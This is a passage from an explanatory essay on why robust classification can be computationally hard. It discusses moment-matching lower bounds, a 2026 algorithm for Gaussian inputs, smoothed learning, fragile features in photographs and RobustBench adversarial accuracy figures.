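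The match in moments is necessary for hardness, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note, but the difficulty fades gradually as fewer moments match. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) gives a measure of this for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, the family of convex optimisation methods from the previous section. If the first j − 1 moments along one hidden direction match and the j-th does not, the hierarchy fails with noticeably fewer than d^(j/2) samples, at least up to a level that grows slightly more slowly than √(log d). In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that means:

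| Matched moments | Samples below which the hierarchy fails |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ |
| 7 | 10¹² |
| 11 | 10¹⁸ |

About a dozen matched moments would thus already put the task out of reach of these methods in practice.

The moments do not have to match the Gaussian's exactly either. The number of samples needed to detect a difference of δ in a moment grows like 1/δ². In the worked case, the fourth moment of class A is about 2 below the Gaussian value. If it were only 0.01 below, a learner would need about 40,000 times as many samples to detect the difference. Layers of almost zero thickness even help the learner, because lattice algorithms can exploit them.

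Photographs seem very different from the construction in this respect. Pictures of ships contain more blue on average than pictures of frogs, so the two classes differ in their first moments. The difference is fairly robust, because an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 can shift the average colour by only 3% of its range. A learner can therefore robustly distinguish ships from frogs better than chance, which no statistical-query learner can do on the 2018 task with a feasible number of queries.

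### Replacing the Gaussian background

The hardness doesn't depend on Gaussian inputs. Suppose each input is a random string of d values, each −1 or +1, and the label is the product of k of them at unknown positions. This is the parity task in another notation. Someone who knows the positions can multiply the signs of those k coordinates, which gives the correct label under any perturbation shorter than 1. The average of any product of fewer than k coordinates is the same in both classes, so the classes have the same low-order moments, as in the 2018 task.

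In *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) use parities to prove that the number of statistical queries needed to learn a rule that depends on k hidden directions in d dimensions can grow like d to a power proportional to k, unless the tolerance is correspondingly small. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of positions that the parity could depend on.

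Gaussian elimination solves this example if the labels have no errors. The tasks of Degwekar and colleagues, which also use bit strings, are hard for every efficient algorithm under cryptographic assumptions. The Gaussian background is therefore mainly there to make the correlations easy to calculate.

### Gaussian inputs without a gap

Removing the gap has a much larger effect. When the combined inputs of the two classes are exactly Gaussian, no empty region separates them. In November 2026, Lange and colleagues proved that robust learning is then about as easy as ordinary learning for a very broad set of functions.

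Their result concerns the boundary volume of a classifier f, the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point to which f gives a different label:

Bdry_r(f) = Pr[f(x + z) ≠ f(x) for some z with ‖z‖ ≤ r].

Boundary volume does not depend on the true label. A classifier's robust loss is at most its ordinary error plus its boundary volume, so a classifier is robust if both are small. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the boundary volume is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −r and r, which is 8% at r = 0.1.

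A function has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most K·r for every r. K is constant for halfspaces and balls, of order √(log m) for an intersection of m halfspaces, of order m for an arbitrary combination of m halfspaces, and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets.

The labels may be noisy or even adversarial. Let opt_K be the lowest error that any function with boundary profile K achieves on the data. The algorithm returns a classifier with error at most opt_K + ε and boundary volume at most a constant times Kr, in time

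d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Setting ε = Kr turns both terms in the exponent into 1/r². The classifier's robust loss is then at most opt_K plus a constant times Kr, and the running time is d^Õ(1/r²).

If Kr is at most of order ε, the exponent is Õ(K²/ε²), which matches the statistical-query lower bound for learning the same functions non-robustly, up to logarithmic factors. Requiring robustness therefore adds little to the running time, which is already long without it. At r = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, ignoring hidden factors, so the algorithm takes 10³⁰⁰ steps in 1,000 dimensions. The running time is polynomial in d only in the sense that the exponent is fixed when r is fixed.

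### How the algorithm certifies robustness

The standard method for Gaussian inputs with unreliable labels is polynomial regression. It finds the low-degree polynomial P that minimises the average of |P(x) − y|, where y is the label, and returns 1 wherever P exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier is accurate but can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial threshold function, and it changes whenever any coordinate crosses 0. About 80% of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.02 of a point where the sign changes, compared with 1.6% for a halfspace through the origin.

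An obvious remedy is to limit how much P can vary within distance r of a typical input. However, computing the largest and smallest values of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard in general. Lange and colleagues avoid this computation by adding one coordinate, a, and learning a polynomial Q(x, a) in d + 1 variables. (GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, proposed this step.) The classifier uses Q(x, 0), and the values at a = r and a = −r serve as bounds on how far Q(x, 0) can move. To make the bounds valid, the algorithm imposes a condition on the slopes of Q:

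‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

This works because Q cannot increase along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), for any point y within distance r of x. For each unit that a falls along this line, the position moves by at most one unit. That movement can raise Q by at most ‖∇ₓQ‖, and the fall in a lowers Q by at least as much. Therefore Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument along the line from (x, −r) to (y, 0) gives Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r).

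The slope condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, so convex optimisation can handle it. The algorithm minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| while keeping the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) below a constant times Kr. It then draws a threshold between 0 and 1 at random. The probability that the threshold gives x the wrong label is at most |Q(x, 0) − y|, and the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the label is at most Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r). (To keep the error within ε of the best possible, the full algorithm uses up to three thresholds in different regions.)

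The last step is to show that a suitable Q exists. Let f be a target function with boundary profile K, and let B(x, a) be 1 if x is in the class 1 region of f after that region has grown outward by a, or shrunk by |a| if a is negative, and 0 otherwise. The average of B(x, r) − B(x, −r) is exactly the boundary volume of f. Averaging B over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes it smooth but introduces an error of about Kσ, so σ can be of order ε/K. The smooth function is close to a polynomial of degree about 1/σ² + r²/σ⁴, which gives the exponent above. Because this polynomial slightly violates the slope condition, the algorithm tolerates a tiny average violation and smooths its output once more. The bounds then hold, up to a small correction, around almost every input.

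### Why the 2018 task is out of reach

This algorithm does not contradict the 2018 lower bound, because the 2018 inputs are not Gaussian along the hidden directions. Polynomial regression of degree at most m learns nothing at all from them, as a short calculation shows. Leave out the label coordinate and let both classes be equally common. For any polynomial P,

|P(x) − y| ≥ (2y − 1)(y − P(x)),

because 2y − 1 is always −1 or +1. On the right, the average of (2y − 1)·y is 1/2. The average of (2y − 1)·P(x) is half the difference between the averages of P over the two classes, which is 0 if P has degree at most m. The average loss is therefore at least 1/2, and the constant polynomial P = 1/2 achieves that without looking at the data.

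The robustness guarantees also concern different radii. Lange and colleagues' guarantee is informative only when r is well below 1/K, whereas the 2018 task has a classifier that withstands perturbations of a large constant length. The isoperimetric inequality mentioned earlier rules out such a classifier for Gaussian inputs if each label is given to half of them.

Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose density has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian. The extension assumes an approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. It still excludes a stack of separate layers, because a stack has many peaks.

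Some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable. Without one, the data could be spread evenly over exponentially many points that lie far apart and carry arbitrary labels. Every labelling of such points has a robust classifier, but a learner cannot infer the unseen labels from those it has seen, so it needs exponentially many samples.

### Wide margins and few directions

A gap does not always make a task hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study inputs that only have to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails in every direction fall off at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. The 2018 inputs meet this condition. The learner is compared with rules that depend on at most k unknown directions. It has to do nearly as well as the best of these rules does when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the inputs. This requirement, called smoothed learning, excludes rules that work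 only because of very fine detail.

In the 2024 version, the running time is d raised to a power that is polynomial in k, 1/σ, 1/ε and the surface area of the rule's boundary. Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, report a later improvement that reduces the exponent to Õ(k/σ²)·log(1/ε) and removes its dependence on the surface area. For fixed k, σ and ε, the running time is then polynomial in d, with or without a gap.

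A rule that is robust to worst-case perturbations is also robust to random noise of a suitable size. If the rule depends on k directions, only the part of the noise inside their span affects it, and that part has typical length σ√k. So a rule that withstands every perturbation of length r also withstands random noise with σ of order r/√k, as long as k is large compared with log(1/ε).

In the 2018 task, r is of order √(k/m), so the tolerable σ is of order 1/√m, about the width of the gap along a single direction. The exponent is then of order k·m, up to logarithmic factors, which is consistent with the lower bound because m grows with d. A task can have a large robustness radius and still be hard because the radius is spread over many hidden directions. For example, a radius of 1.5 spread over 100 hidden directions corresponds to noise of only about 0.15 in each.

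Tasks of this kind are hard only if the number of relevant directions grows or the gap along each one shrinks. In the parity example, the gap stays fixed and the number of directions grows. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) shows that a single halfspace, which depends on only one direction, is learnable in the smoothed model even when the inputs are strings of −1s and +1s.

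If all inputs have length at most 1, Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a running time whose exponent does not involve d. Their algorithm learns an intersection of k halfspaces with margin r in time poly(d) · k^poly(log k, 1/r, 1/ε), whereas earlier methods needed time exponential in k. The learned classifier is nearly as accurate on unperturbed inputs as the best intersection is under attack, but it need not be robust. This guarantee is weaker than the one Lange and colleagues achieve for Gaussian inputs.

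### Layers in an ordinary learning problem

Diakonikolas and Kane show that moment matching arises whenever polynomial regression fails, so it is less contrived than it may look. Suppose a rule such as a halfspace is averaged over noise of standard deviation σ. Either some polynomial of degree m approximates the result to within a constant times ε, or there is a way to label Gaussian inputs so that the labels correlate noticeably with the rule but with no polynomial of degree up to m. This follows from linear programming duality, which implies that such a labelling exists whenever no good approximation does. In that case, hiding the relevant direction makes learning hard for statistical-query algorithms, with complexity d^Ω(m).

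For halfspaces, Diakonikolas and Kane construct part of the bad example explicitly. Along the hidden direction, the inputs with label 1 match m moments of a Gaussian but leave a large share of each interval of length 1/√m empty, so they form layers much like the classes of the 2018 task. The resulting lower bound is d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)) when σ is at least ε, close to the known running time.

Learning a halfspace from unreliable labels is among the most studied problems in machine learning, so layered data also arise outside adversarial robustness. But these examples are less striking than the 2018 task in one respect, because the inputs as a whole are Gaussian and the labels are so noisy that the best halfspace is more accurate than random guessing by at most a constant times 1/√m.

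Noise also limits how hard such problems can be. Noise of level σ multiplies the degree-j Hermite component of a rule over Gaussian inputs by (1 + σ²)^(−j/2). At σ = 0.5, this factor is below 1% from degree 42 onward. Polynomial regression can therefore omit high-degree components and learn every rule in this setting in time d^O(log(1/ε)/σ²).

### Fragile features in photographs

Robust learning is hard even without the label coordinate, and a designer could add such a coordinate to any hard task. But the coordinate is a fragile signal that predicts the label, and of the four ingredients it has the clearest counterpart in real data.

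Ilyas and co-workers demonstrated this in 2019. For each training image in CIFAR-10, they chose a random class, altered the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. Almost all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on this data classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the right class in unaltered photographs.

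Some adversarial examples lack such patterns. Nakkiran replied in the same year with perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. Adversarial examples can thus exploit either features of the data or peculiarities of a particular network.

Fragile features explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but a robust solution may still be easy to find, as it is in the clustered data of Li and colleagues.

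### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

Adversarial training has made considerable progress since 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with a standard set of strong attacks. In its CIFAR-10 table, as of April 2026, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8/255. These are the best listed networks from selected years:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
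|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues cited an accuracy below 50% as evidence that defences were still far from robust. The highest accuracy in the table is now almost 30 points above that of 2018's best defence, and the 66.1% network mentioned earlier ranks twelfth. The newest entries date from 2024, so the table does not show whether progress has continued since.

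Accuracy falls more under attack on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy of the top network in RobustBench falls from 75.22% to 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, defences have reached at least 59.6% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255.

Clean accuracy may be too strict a standard. Bartoldson and co-workers, who trained the top CIFAR-10 network, estimated that people would also level off near 90% on attacked images, because some of these images no longer clearly show their original class. That would leave a gap of about 16 points between the network and people.

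These results show that CIFAR-10 as a whole does not resemble the 2018 task, where a feasible statistical-query learner cannot robustly beat chance, but part of the dataset might. For example, a two-class task could have a robust signal that is easy to learn in 70% of its inputs and draw the other 30% from the hidden-subspace distribution. A robust classifier would exist for all of the inputs, but a feasible statistical-query learner would level off at about 85% robust accuracy.

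How the benchmark scores rose is more informative than their current level. The best CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and RobustBench lists it as using no extra real data. If the image generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, its output contained no information about photographs that those images lacked. In that case, the gains came from extracting more from the same data, with larger networks and far more computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) calls adversarial training "notoriously resource-intensive". This history weakens the explanation that robustness simply needs more real data, but it is compatible with each further point requiring much more computation.

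### The size of the perturbations

The perturbations in the theorem are small by the standards of these benchmarks. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. To compare it with Gaussian data, we can rescale the colour values to variance 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.23 for ImageNet on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant factor, the lengths are:

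| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical length, √d | 55 | 388 |
| Radius in the theorem, (log d)^0.49 | 2.8 (5% of the length) | 3.4 (0.9%) |
| Largest benchmark perturbation | 7 (13%) | 26 (7%) |

The benchmark attacks are thus about 2.5 times as large as the theorem's radius for CIFAR-10 and almost eight times as large for ImageNet. The percentages are the same for the maximum-norm version of the task, where they measure the change in each coordinate relative to its standard deviation. In so few dimensions, the hidden-subspace task may not have a robust classifier at the radius the benchmarks use, and whether the lower bound takes effect is an open question.

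This limitation applies to the 2018 construction, not to hard robust tasks in general. In the cryptographic task from Bubeck and colleagues' 2019 version, the radius is a constant fraction of the typical length. That task has no Gaussian background or hidden subspace, but its data are strings of pseudorandom bits, which resemble photographs even less than the 2018 data do.

### What an artificial example can refute

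Hardness for natural distributions remains the main open question, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge, but their artificial task settles a more general one. It shows that finding a robust classifier is not always feasible for statistical-query learners, even when one exists and the data determine it. A single counterexample is enough to show this, however strange its distribution. The result therefore refutes, for these learners, an assumption behind the argument that a good enough training method will eventually find a robust image classifier because people recognise objects robustly, so one exists, and photographs are plentiful.

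The counterexample is much weaker evidence about any particular data set. Worst-case hardness is common in learning theory and often has little effect in practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that even halfspaces are intractable to learn without strong assumptions about the data, yet linear classifiers have worked well on real problems for decades. Most real data sets are evidently not worst cases for learning halfspaces. It is still unknown whether the same is true for robust classification.
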